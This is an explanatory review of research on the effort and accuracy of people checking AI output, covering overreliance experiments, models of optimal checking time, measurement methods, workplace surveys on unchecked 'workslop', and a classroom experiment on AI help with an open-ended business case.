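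In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had already tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Many earlier experiments had found that people accepted just as many wrong answers from AI systems with explanations as without them, even though explanations ought to help people spot mistakes. Some researchers blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the tasks, so people had little reason to check.

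In five online studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an answer that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the system's path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

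- **Difficulty.** Without an explanation, participants accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). A highlighted path reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50) but made no difference in easy ones. The researchers had predicted that it would help in medium mazes too, and it didn't.
- **Ease of checking the explanation.** A highlighted path led to less overreliance than the same path written out as "left, up, right". The written version did no better than having no explanation.
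- **Obvious errors.** In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.
- **Reward.** Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.
- **Willingness to pay.** Participants gave up more of their reward for an explanation when the maze was harder, and for a highlighted path than for a written one.

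These results fit the model well. The bonus raises the benefit of success, and a highlighted path works like an increase in α because it lets the same effort expose more errors. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 percent of respondents also said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check AI answers.

The experiments can't distinguish people who checked the suggestion from people who ignored it and solved the maze themselves, since both would reject a wrong answer. They also varied difficulty while keeping the criterion clear. Even the largest maze has one right exit, and anyone can confirm a highlighted path by following it with a finger. The teamwork advice has no such path to follow. An explanation of why a bonus would suit the company is itself a set of claims to check and evaluate, so it may be more like the written directions than the highlighted path.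 Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings extend to open-ended tasks with no correct answer.

### How checking time depends on the error rate

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses minutes instead of abstract payoffs. The title comes from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who shaved with two razors to save 44 seconds and then lost two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo complains that many studies of AI and productivity similarly measure how long a task takes with AI but leave out the time people spend afterward dealing with its mistakes.

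In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. It has the same general shape as the detection function of Huang and colleagues, with steep early gains that level off.

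Suppose an error takes κ minutes to find and *R* minutes to repair, but leads to a loss of *c* minutes if the reviewer misses it. Checking saves time only if the error rate, *q*, is above κ/(*c* − *R*). With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 lost if it is missed, that threshold is about 0.85 percent. Above it, the best checking time is κ ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/κ) minutes.

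| AI error rate | Best checking time | Drafts with an error left |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0.5% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that a better AI system doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to use unchecked. Before that point, the reviewer checks better drafts less, stopping when the remaining risk is no longer worth another minute of checking. Making errors easier to find improves the finished work because it lowers the threshold at which the reviewer stops. This suggests that unclear criteria could do lasting harm to quality. If the average time to find an error rose from 5 minutes to 50, the threshold would rise to about 8.5 percent, and ten times as many errors would remain in drafts from a system that is wrong 10 or 30 percent of the time.

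A reviewer who trusts an AI system too much saves time on checking but loses more time later. If they believe the error rate is 3 percent when it is really 30 percent, they spend about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra errors leave them 33.5 minutes worse off overall. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

### A test with AI reviewers

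Lijo tested some of these predictions in an experiment in which all the reviewers were AI agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5. Lijo states that the experiment shows nothing directly about people.

Each agent reviewed a brief containing nine financial figures for three companies, which a smaller Claude model had drafted. Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the drafts. The agent could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. With those values, checking all nine lines saves time on average if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error.

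When the instructions gave the true error rate, the agents checked more as it rose, but in 96 percent of reviews they made either no lookups or all nine. They checked nothing in three quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2 percent, and everything in every review at 10 percent and above. Neither Lijo's formula nor the default model of Huang and colleagues predicts this all-or-nothing pattern, because both allow for moderate amounts of checking. Partial checks would have been useful, since in a separate test with a fixed number of lookups, the agents caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup and 48 percent with three.

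Lijo then gave the agents 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30 percent. When the instructions stated the true rate, the agents made lookups in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When the instructions put the rate at 3 percent, the agents made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in 9 of the 40 briefs. In this experiment, agents corrected the figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed the error, so the false rate let errors through only by reducing how much the agents checked.

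A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the agent called the 3 percent figure unverified but checked nothing.

The false rate was below the 4.5 percent break-even point and the true rate was far above it, so an agent that skipped the check correctly followed the arithmetic in its instructions. A person would rarely know the prices so exactly, and might check anyway, from habit or professional pride. The task was also well-defined, since nine lookups settled everything.

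### When nobody knows the error rate

These models usually start by assuming that the worker knows how often the AI system is wrong. Huang and colleagues also consider mistaken beliefs, and in the worked example these can matter more than skill. A worker with a reliability of 1 who thinks the AI system is right more than about 94 percent of the time will check nothing, and the success rate falls from 80 to 65 percent.

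People often don't know how often AI makes mistakes, and want to. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) asked to know "how frequently AI is wrong". Finding out takes a lot of checking. By Lijo's calculation, someone who wants 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.85 percent needs to check about 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. For the teamwork advice, people would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

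An average error rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw an uncertainty estimate for the whole answer reported searching the internet for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. Participants who saw no estimate did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who learn about the AI system as they use it. They find out how good an answer was only if they verify it, and otherwise form a vaguer and more favorable impression. A user who stops checking therefore loses the best way to learn that they should start again.

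The simulated users could also influence one another. With a weak AI system and hard tasks, Biswas found that overreliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1, when seeing colleagues use unchecked answers made users more inclined to do the same. Biswas uses the simulation to isolate causes rather than to make forecasts, and the numbers depend on the chosen settings.

### When the worker struggles with the same cases

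In the model, a worker who catches an AI error succeeds at redoing the task as often as they would at any other task. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), another model of workers who review and correct AI output, also assumes that human and AI success are independent. But tasks that an AI system gets wrong may also be hard for people, and a worker who has just read a plausible wrong answer may struggle to think of a different one.

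The result of the worked example changes if the worker does worse on tasks the AI system got wrong. Suppose the worker still succeeds 75 percent of the time overall, but only half the time on those tasks. Catching an error is then worth less, so even a very capable reviewer, with a reliability of 1, puts in less effort. Success falls from 80 percent to 73, and the AI system now makes this worker's results slightly worse. Huang and colleagues consider a version in which harder tasks lower both success rates, and it still produces both gains and losses in quality. They also let workers reuse part of a faulty output, which makes the work easier to redo but hardly changes the results.

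### When the result is neither right nor wrong

The basic model also treats every result as a success or a failure. Huang and colleagues show that the same equations work if expected quality scores replace the two success probabilities and the worker repairs some of any missing quality. Biswas gives partly correct answers half credit. Both changes suit a report that is 70 percent right, but someone still needs a scale for scoring it. When people work out their criteria as they read, as the participants grading named entities did, the scale can change during the review.

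When a task is ill-defined, a checker can also more easily reject good work by mistake. The basic model assumes that workers may miss errors but never reject a correct answer. To show how real data could supply the model's numbers, Huang and colleagues used 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7 percent of cases when working alone and 39.5 percent with the AI system's predictions. The AI system alone matched the experts in 36.8 percent. After removing the cases in which the clinician seemed to have overruled a correct AI answer (4.9 percent of the total), Huang and colleagues estimated from these figures that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI system's errors.

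Reviewers may reject correct outputs more often if they are unsure what a good answer looks like. If the most reliable worker in the example also rejected and redid one in five correct outputs, success would fall from 80 to 77 percent, and the redoing would take extra time.

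## How checking effort is measured, and what workers report

Models of checking treat effort as a single quantity, such as the minutes a reviewer spends on a draft. Researchers measuring real people's effort have to choose what to record, and two measures of the same review can lead to conflicting conclusions about how much effort it took.

Research on translation helps explain why. Many translators earn part of their living from post-editing, which means correcting machine translations. The linguist Hans Krings asked translators to think aloud while post-editing, and in *Repairing Texts* (2001) he divided their effort into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the job takes. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving words. Cognitive effort is the thinking it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do about it.

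Suppose the manager who asked for teamwork advice reads "A group bonus will improve cooperation", spends half an hour looking up the study and thinking hard about the sales staff, and changes "will" to "may". The technical effort is only one word. If the manager then pastes in the company's standard two-page introduction, the technical effort is much larger, even though pasting takes almost no thought.

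### What the instruments record

The simplest way to measure checking effort is to time it, but a timer doesn't show what someone was doing while it ran. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, split the time people spent on short tasks with a chatbot into writing the prompt, waiting for the response, and everything after that. Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing prompts and 37.6 seconds reading the response, checking it and writing the final answer. Because the second figure combines these activities, it doesn't show how long checking took.

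Logs labeled by activity divide the time more finely. Mozannar and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers to work with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types. The programmers then watched a recording of their own session and labeled each part with one of twelve activities. Thinking about or verifying suggestions took about 22 percent of the time. One label covered postponed thinking, since programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and examined it later. A timer that stops at acceptance would miss that work. However, the method relies on people remembering what they were thinking, and it is too slow for thousands of sessions.

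Edit distance measures technical effort as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the AI's draft into the final version. A computer can calculate it for a whole company's documents without interrupting anyone. Keystroke logs add the order and timing of the changes, including words that someone typed and then deleted. Neither method records reading without typing, which is how most checking happens.

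*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists eye tracking, pupil size, skin conductance and electrical brain activity among the existing methods for detecting signs of cognitive effort. An eye tracker can show that a manager never looked at the paragraph with a crucial assumption. If the manager looked at it for twenty seconds, the tracker can't distinguish careful thought from confusion or daydreaming. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light.

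A secondary task measures how much attention a person has to spare. For example, a reviewer might press a button whenever a tone sounds, and slower responses suggest the review is taking more of their attention. But the tones can disrupt the review, and response times don't show whether the reviewer was thinking about the right things.

Researchers most often measure checking effort with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task they have just finished. The full version covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they did. Figliè and colleagues summarize criticisms that researchers often use it because it is easy, without being clear about what it measures, and that they change the questions or scoring without explaining why. People also rate the task as a whole, so the ratings don't separate the effort of checking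 from the effort of writing a prompt. A low score may mean that checking was easy or that the person didn't check.

An experiment by Figliè and colleagues shows why relying on a single measure can mislead. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard of charts or a chatbot that answered questions about the same kind of factory data. Each person completed three tasks, each of which required combining more pieces of information than the last. Chatbot users reported less mental workload overall and finished the less demanding tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither group was consistently more accurate, which the workload questionnaire alone would not have shown.

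### What it means when people edit very little

If a worker sends out an AI draft unchanged, the draft may have been good or the worker may not have checked it properly. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, warn hospitals about this ambiguity. They recommend combining edit records with the time staff spend reviewing and editing, to estimate the workload and find the kinds of output that need the most correction.

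Recording review time as well as edits helps measure checking effort, but only up to a point. One manager may research the teamwork advice for forty minutes and leave it unchanged, while another skims it for one minute and does the same. Their edit logs are identical, but their review times differ. Even so, review time doesn't show whether the first manager's research would have exposed a false claim.

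To measure how well a reviewer catches errors, researchers can plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. The share found is the detection rate. This works well for a price table, where a researcher can change one price and be certain it is wrong. For advice, a researcher can plant an invented study or an arithmetic mistake, but can't so easily plant a recommendation that everyone would agree is bad.

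Researchers also cannot assume that the human is right whenever a person and an AI system disagree. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models and hospital staff extracted quality measures from patient records. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the AI system was correct and the human was wrong. Someone had to examine each discrepancy to discover this. Counting every human correction as an AI error would have greatly overstated the AI system's errors and hidden those of the reviewers.

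### Judging accuracy without an answer key

When a task has no answer key, researchers usually have several experts judge the work and see how often they agree. OpenAI did this for GDPval (2025), a test of AI models on realistic work from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation compared finished work, such as reports or slide decks, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each piece. Human graders agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time.

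The experts agreed 71 percent of the time, well above the roughly 50 percent expected by chance, so they were responding to real differences in the work. But their disagreements limit how precisely anyone can score a reviewer. If researchers used one expert's choices as the answer key, a second expert would appear to be wrong 29 percent of the time. Some of those cases might be careless mistakes, and others might be reasonable differences over whether, for example, a thorough report is better than a short one.

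Even high agreement among experts would not prove them right, because experts with the same training can share a blind spot or be impressed by the same polished formatting. Individual judges can also be inconsistent. Duke researchers who rated the same idea twice did not always give it the same rating. For ill-defined work, a reviewer's "accuracy" therefore measures how closely the reviewer's judgment matches that of other informed people.

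### How people misjudge the time they save

Surveys often ask people how much time AI saves them or how long they spend checking its output. Yu and colleagues tested how well people estimate such things in three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in the United States.

The 24 tasks ranged from adding 27 and 56 to writing a product review of a water bottle, and each took less than five minutes to do alone. In the main comparison, 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without AI. Then 1,001 people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers removed wrong and careless answers, so the times are for acceptable work. The effort scores come from the NASA-TLX, on a seven-point scale.

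| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could have been due to chance. People predicted their own unaided speed well, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. They correctly predicted how hard the work would feel with AI, but overestimated how hard it would feel without it. On the easier versions of the tasks, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 seconds without it.

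The optimism was specific to AI. When people imagined getting help from another, highly intelligent participant, they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

In the other two studies, participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 versus 1.99 in one study). These differences are harder to interpret because people who chose AI may have found the tasks harder to begin with. In the study with those scores, participants used AI for 47 percent of tasks, while a separate sample had predicted 33 percent.

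Brief experience with AI did not correct the mistake. In the third study, some participants had to do their first two tasks with AI, while others did them alone. The first group then chose AI for 44.5 percent of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7 percent in the second group. The first group was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Both measurements came from a single session, so they don't show what people learn over months of use.

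*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,237 people. Participants expected AI to save 68.5 seconds, but completion times with and without it did not differ significantly overall. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. Because the researchers, the method and many of the tasks were the same, this experiment adds less support than an independent replication would.

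It does show that time and reported effort are different things. AI users reported 0.61 points less effort on the seven-point scale even though they were no faster overall. The correlation between time and effort scores was only 0.26, so each explains about 7 percent of the variation in the other. A worker who says that AI made a job easier did not necessarily finish it faster.

In one task, participants had to build an argument with the same logical form as an example about rain and rainbows. They expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who didn't. GPT-4o's answers tended to be long and hard to follow, and participants spent 114 seconds longer dealing with the response than writing the prompt.

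All of these tasks were so short that opening a chat window and typing a request took up much of the time. AI could save hours on a long report even if people misjudge how many. But in an experiment by the research group METR, professional software developers also expected AI to speed them up, and they took 19 percent longer with it. The participants in the short tasks were also predicting how long work would take, whereas surveyed workers recall how long it took. Still, the participants were most wrong about how long AI-assisted work takes, which is what workers are asked to estimate in surveys of checking time.

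### What knowledge workers say about their effort

The most detailed survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which sells AI assistants. In it, 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week described 936 usable real examples, from a nurse's pamphlet for diabetic patients to a trader's search for new strategies.

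For each example, participants said whether AI had changed how much effort six kinds of thinking took. The six kinds come from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to describe learning goals. Its "evaluation" category includes both checking and judging usefulness.

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling information | 72% | 24% | 4% |
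| Organizing and summarizing ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluation | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Evaluation stands out because participants were three to four times as likely to say AI had made it harder. Even so, more than half said it had become easier. That doesn't necessarily mean they could judge quality with less work. Lee and colleagues point out that people may report less effort because AI helped them think, because they left the thinking to it, or because they did less thinking. Some may also have been describing how easy the whole task felt.

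Participants said they had thought critically in 59 percent of the examples. The odds of saying so halved with each additional point of confidence in the AI system on a five-point scale. People who were confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output were more likely to report critical thinking. These are correlations, so confidence in the AI may have reduced checking, or people may have been more confident in the AI on tasks that needed less checking.

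In their written answers, participants gave reasons for not checking. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota to keep the job. Fifty-eight said they had difficulty inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. Eleven said that checking wasn't their responsibility. One of them explained that another part of the team verified and rewrote the marketing copy, so the company's total effort may have been no lower even though this person did little checking.

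### Unchecked work and "workslop"

In a much larger survey, 66 percent of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (Lockey and Gillespie, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, 2025). The survey reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Of these, 32,352 were workers. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) presents the survey, which the University of Melbourne conducted with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that also helps fund the university's research on trust.

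Employees were describing their own behavior and had little reason to exaggerate something that makes them look careless. But the figure counts people, not pieces of work, so it doesn't mean two thirds of AI output goes unchecked. Someone who once used a list of lunch options without reading it counts the same as someone who never reads the contracts AI drafts for them. Skipping a check can also be sensible when errors are rare or harmless.

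When one person skips a check, a colleague may have to do it. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* describes their September 2025 online survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, 40% of whom said they had received workslop in the past month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the time lost at 1 hour and 56 minutes per incident.

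From these answers, BetterUp estimated a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people with 40 percent affected, that is about $9 million a year. BetterUp benefits from a large figure because it sells coaching and training that it presents as a remedy.

The economist Jason Collins (2025) criticized the method in a blog post, *Is there an AI workslop problem?* He notes that the survey asked how much of the work people received seemed AI-generated and looked complete but was unhelpful, low in quality or lacking in effort. People also send each other bad work without AI, so the harm from AI work depends on what the same colleague would have sent otherwise. The question also left out good AI work that saved the recipient time.

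BetterUp partly answers the first objection. In Jacobs, *Stop the workslop*, the company's research scientist Alex Liebscher says each incident takes about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. If that is right, AI accounts for about a sixth of the two hours, and the yearly cost to the 10,000-person company falls from $9 million to about $1.5 million. Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because recipients would have to guess how long they would have spent on the same work done without AI.

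In Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, 53 percent of the same respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they had sent to colleagues was unhelpful or low in effort or quality. Many said they felt stretched too thin. Later rounds of the research have found similar results. BetterUp's *Workslop* reports that 55 percent of Canadian desk workers admitted to sending such work and 44 percent had received it in the past month.

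### Estimates of weekly checking time

Several companies have published estimates of how long people spend checking AI output each week. All the companies in the table sell software, and some market it as a solution to the problem they measured.

| Sponsor | Who answered | Time per week | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 2,275 senior finance decision-makers | Nearly 13 hours | Reconstructing, validating and defending outputs |
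| Glean | 6,000 full-time digital workers | 6.4 hours | Supplying context, supervising outputs, debugging and cleaning up |
| Foxit | Executives | 4 hours 20 minutes | Validating outputs |
| Foxit | Other users | 3 hours 50 minutes | Reviewing outputs |
| UnlikelyAI | 1,000 decision-makers | 2 hours 30 minutes | Verifying, checking or redoing staff's AI output |

The highest estimate comes from a study that the accounting software company Sage paid the market research firm IDC to conduct, and which Sage reported in its press release *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* (2026). The release describes the time that "finance professionals" spend, but the respondents were senior decision-makers, according to Insightful Accountant's *Sage releases IDC whitepaper*, and may have been estimating their staff's hours as well as their own. Accounting Today's *Time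 saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* says 19 percent reported more than 30 hours a week, which would leave less than ten hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. Some of these respondents were probably including financial controls that they would need even without AI, or adding up the work of a whole team.

The Glean survey, reported in Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), *The Work AI Index 2026*, asked workers about their own time. The 6.4 hours cover everything people do to make AI usable, which the report calls "botsitting". Workers spent 2.3 of those hours giving the AI system background information, 2.2 supervising its outputs, 1.7 debugging and 0.2 on other tasks. Supervising outputs is the closest to checking, so the relevant figure is nearer to two hours than six. Part of the debugging time also counts towards the verification burden because it includes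 correcting errors found by checking.

Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40 percent of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33 percent for those with weaker results. The survey can't show whether the extra botsitting produced the better results. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans toward technology companies, senior staff and frequent AI users.

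The same report says that 39 percent of AI users sometimes deliver AI-assisted work without checking it fully. It also says that 69 percent ship work they haven't verified, don't understand or can't defend. That figure is a less direct measure of checking, because the behaviors listed under it include using unapproved software, which people can do whether or not they check the result.

The figure from UnlikelyAI, a company that promotes more reliable alternatives to language models, is based on employers' guesses. Quinn, in *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms £29 Billion A Year*, reports that decision-makers estimated that their staff spent 2 hours 30 minutes checking AI output and 2 hours 41 minutes using AI. UnlikelyAI scaled the checking time up to every large business in the United Kingdom to reach £29 billion a year. Ninety-nine percent of the decision-makers also said that their staff regularly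 checked AI output. This is compatible with the Melbourne finding, since people who usually check may sometimes not bother, but managers often don't see when they skip it.

The Foxit survey, which Accounting Today also describes, compares checking time with time saved. Executives estimated that they saved 4.6 hours a week, and other users estimated 3.6. After subtracting the time they spent checking, executives gained 16 minutes a week and other users lost 14. Both results are small differences between two rough guesses, so a 10 percent error in either guess could reverse the result.

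Government figures show smaller time savings than the Glean survey, in which workers reported saving about 11 hours a week. The U.S. Census Bureau asked workers who had used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). A quarter said less than one hour, and 31 percent said one to two hours. The Census Bureau surveyed workers in general, while Glean surveyed people who work mainly on computers, which explains some of the difference. Both groups had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. They may also not have known about errors that colleagues fixed later. Lijo criticizes many productivity studies for leaving out this repair work.

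The weekly estimates range from about two hours to thirteen, mostly because the surveys define the work differently and ask different people, so averaging them wouldn't give a reliable figure. The experiments on short tasks suggest that people may underestimate how long AI-assisted work takes, but a questionnaire about the hidden burdens of AI may raise their estimates by prompting them to recall annoyances. Nobody has compared these answers with timed records of the same people, so the size and direction of the error are unknown.

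### What self-reports can establish

Workers are the best source on whether checking feels tiring, what they try to check and why they sometimes skip it. Across the surveys, many workers report that checking is a burden, and many say they knowingly let some output through unchecked. But people can't report errors they never noticed, so surveys can't establish how well they check.

A small German study illustrates the difference between feeling able to verify an answer and having a correct one. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) questioned students and staff at one university campus in three rounds, with 21, 36 and 23 participants, and also set four mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on a simple percentage problem to 47.8 percent on the hardest, which involved finding the best solution under several constraints.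 On that problem, the share of people who believed the AI's solution was correct exceeded the success rate by 34.6 percentage points, though fewer people thought they could prove it was correct.

The researchers call this a pilot, and it supports only tentative conclusions. They recruited whoever was available, some people joined or left between rounds, and in a group of 23, one person changes a result by more than four percentage points. They asked participants whether they could verify a solution but did not test whether they could. All four problems had right answers, so the study shows how confidence can fail on difficult tasks but does not cover ill-defined ones.

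None of these surveys compares the effort of checking clear tasks with the effort of checking unclear ones. Lee and colleagues come closest, with written answers in which 125 of their 319 participants described using objective criteria, such as whether code ran or a document met a client's specifications. Seventy-seven described subjective criteria, such as whether advice would work in a social care service with little money. The researchers note that every criterion is subjective to some degree.

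They compared tasks in which people used AI to create something, find information or get advice, and found no significant difference in the reported effort of evaluation. These categories don't match the distinction between clear and unclear tasks. "Advice" includes both checking whether a document follows a set of rules and guidance on a decision, which may be as open as the teamwork question. "Creation" includes both a working computer program and an illustration for a website.

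The workslop research suggests that unclear standards matter in offices, but doesn't measure how much. Forty-one percent of employees said their leaders encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. One vice president complained of a mandate with "no specification on what quality AI output looks like specific to work". According to Niederhoffer and colleagues, such mandates lead people to use AI for show and pass the remaining work to whoever receives the result. A survey could test the effect of unclear standards by asking people, for each piece of AI output, whether they knew what a good result would look like before they read it and how long they spent on it.

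## Experiments on AI use in well-defined and ill-defined tasks

Researchers can test how AI changes people's work by randomly assigning them to do the same task with or without it, whereas surveyed workers can only guess how their work would have gone without AI. In *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?*, Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues (2026) asked students in Denmark how a company should motivate its staff to work as a team, and randomly gave about half of them a chatbot.

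They conclude that AI reduced weaker students' mental work but overloaded stronger students, who had more text to judge and fit into their answers than they could manage in the time available. If they are right, checking AI output on an ill-defined task can take so much effort that capable people do worse with AI than without it. Their results support the claim about weaker students much better than the claim about stronger ones.

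### A business case with no right answer

The researchers ran the experiment at Aarhus University in October and November 2023 and analyzed data from 141 people, almost all of them students. Everyone watched a 13-minute video about a drug company whose scientists can earn bonuses of up to 20 percent of their salary by meeting individual targets for papers, patents and grant applications. The bonuses do not depend on the quality of the work. One scientist in the video complains about colleagues who take credit after contributing little, another calls the bonuses demotivating, and two professors explain theories of motivation. Scientists are also leaving, and funding is 40 percent below its peak.

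Both groups first wrote a baseline answer without AI, spending 22 minutes on how well the company motivated individual scientists. They then had another 22 minutes to write about what the company should consider when motivating teamwork. For this second answer, the AI group could use GPT-4 through a chat window, while the control group could use the internet but no chatbot.

Two of the researchers graded all the answers from 1 to 10. Their grades differed by less than a point on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They wanted answers to identify the main problems in the case, use the right terminology and offer relevant insights, but the question didn't include these criteria. One student submitted ten general tips for teamwork and ten things to avoid. This answer got a 5 because it didn't address the company's problems. Another student, who also had the chatbot, suggested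 tying bonuses to project milestones, discussed how to discourage free riding, and got a 10.

### How weaker and stronger students did

Bergenholtz and colleagues counted students as weaker if their first answer earned 5 or less, and as stronger if it earned 6 or more. Their regression results imply these average grades for the second answer:

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
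| Weaker students | 3.8 | 5.4 | +1.6 |
| Stronger students | 5.8 | 5.6 | −0.2 |

The weaker students' gain is too large to attribute to chance. The stronger students' loss of 0.19 points has a standard error of 0.44, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about 0.7. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI made stronger students do worse.

The reported decline comes from a different comparison, between the stronger students' first and second answers. Their grades fell, but some drop was likely even without the chatbot. Grades depend partly on luck, so a group chosen for its high first grades includes people who did unusually well that time and tend to score lower the next, an effect called regression to the mean. Grades also fell among the stronger students who had no chatbot, from at least 6 each on the first answer to an average of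 5.8 on the second.

The AI group also seems to have started out ahead. Its average grade on the first answer, before anyone had AI, was 5.6, compared with 4.6 for the control group. The researchers assigned whole sessions of 24 people to one condition or the other. There were only about six sessions, so one or two unusually strong ones could have produced the gap.

This makes the average benefit of AI hard to estimate. From the first answer to the second, the average grade fell by 0.15 points in the AI group and 0.31 in the control group, which suggests a benefit of less than 0.2 points. A regression that adjusts for each student's first grade puts the benefit at 0.82 points. The estimates differ because the regression treats much of the gap in first grades as luck that would not have lasted. If the students in the AI group were in fact more able, the regression counts some of their ability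 as a benefit of AI. The 1.6-point gain for weaker students may also be too high, because the weaker students in the AI group may have started ahead of those in the control group.

The contrast between weaker and stronger students also depends on the grade cutoff used to separate them. It remains statistically significant with a cutoff of 6, but not with 4 or 7. In a supplementary analysis that uses the full range of first grades and adjusts for many background variables, the estimated benefit of AI shrinks as the first grade rises, but stays above zero up to a first grade of about 8.6. The downward trend could be due to chance.

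### Cognitive load inversion

Bergenholtz and colleagues explain their results as "cognitive load inversion". Weaker students had struggled to understand the case, organize an argument and write it up all at once. The chatbot gave them a structure, vocabulary and a draft, which reduced the intrinsic load of the task. Stronger students could already do these things, so the chatbot's long answers mostly added extraneous load. These students had to compare a lot of new text with their own ideas, which left less capacity for thinking about the case.

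The researchers link this to the expertise-reversal effect, a finding from research on teaching that help for beginners can be useless or even harmful to people who know the subject. A recipe that explains how to separate an egg helps a beginner, but an experienced cook has to hunt for the next step among instructions they don't need. Bergenholtz and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of this effect, which was not designed to cover generative AI.

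The main evidence comes from interviews with 18 students in the AI group, seven weaker and eleven stronger, within a day of the experiment. Weaker students said they felt lost during the first task and more relaxed during the second. One used the chatbot "for everything". Another admitted that they lacked the basic knowledge to understand its output. These students felt relieved partly because they skipped the work of evaluating that output.

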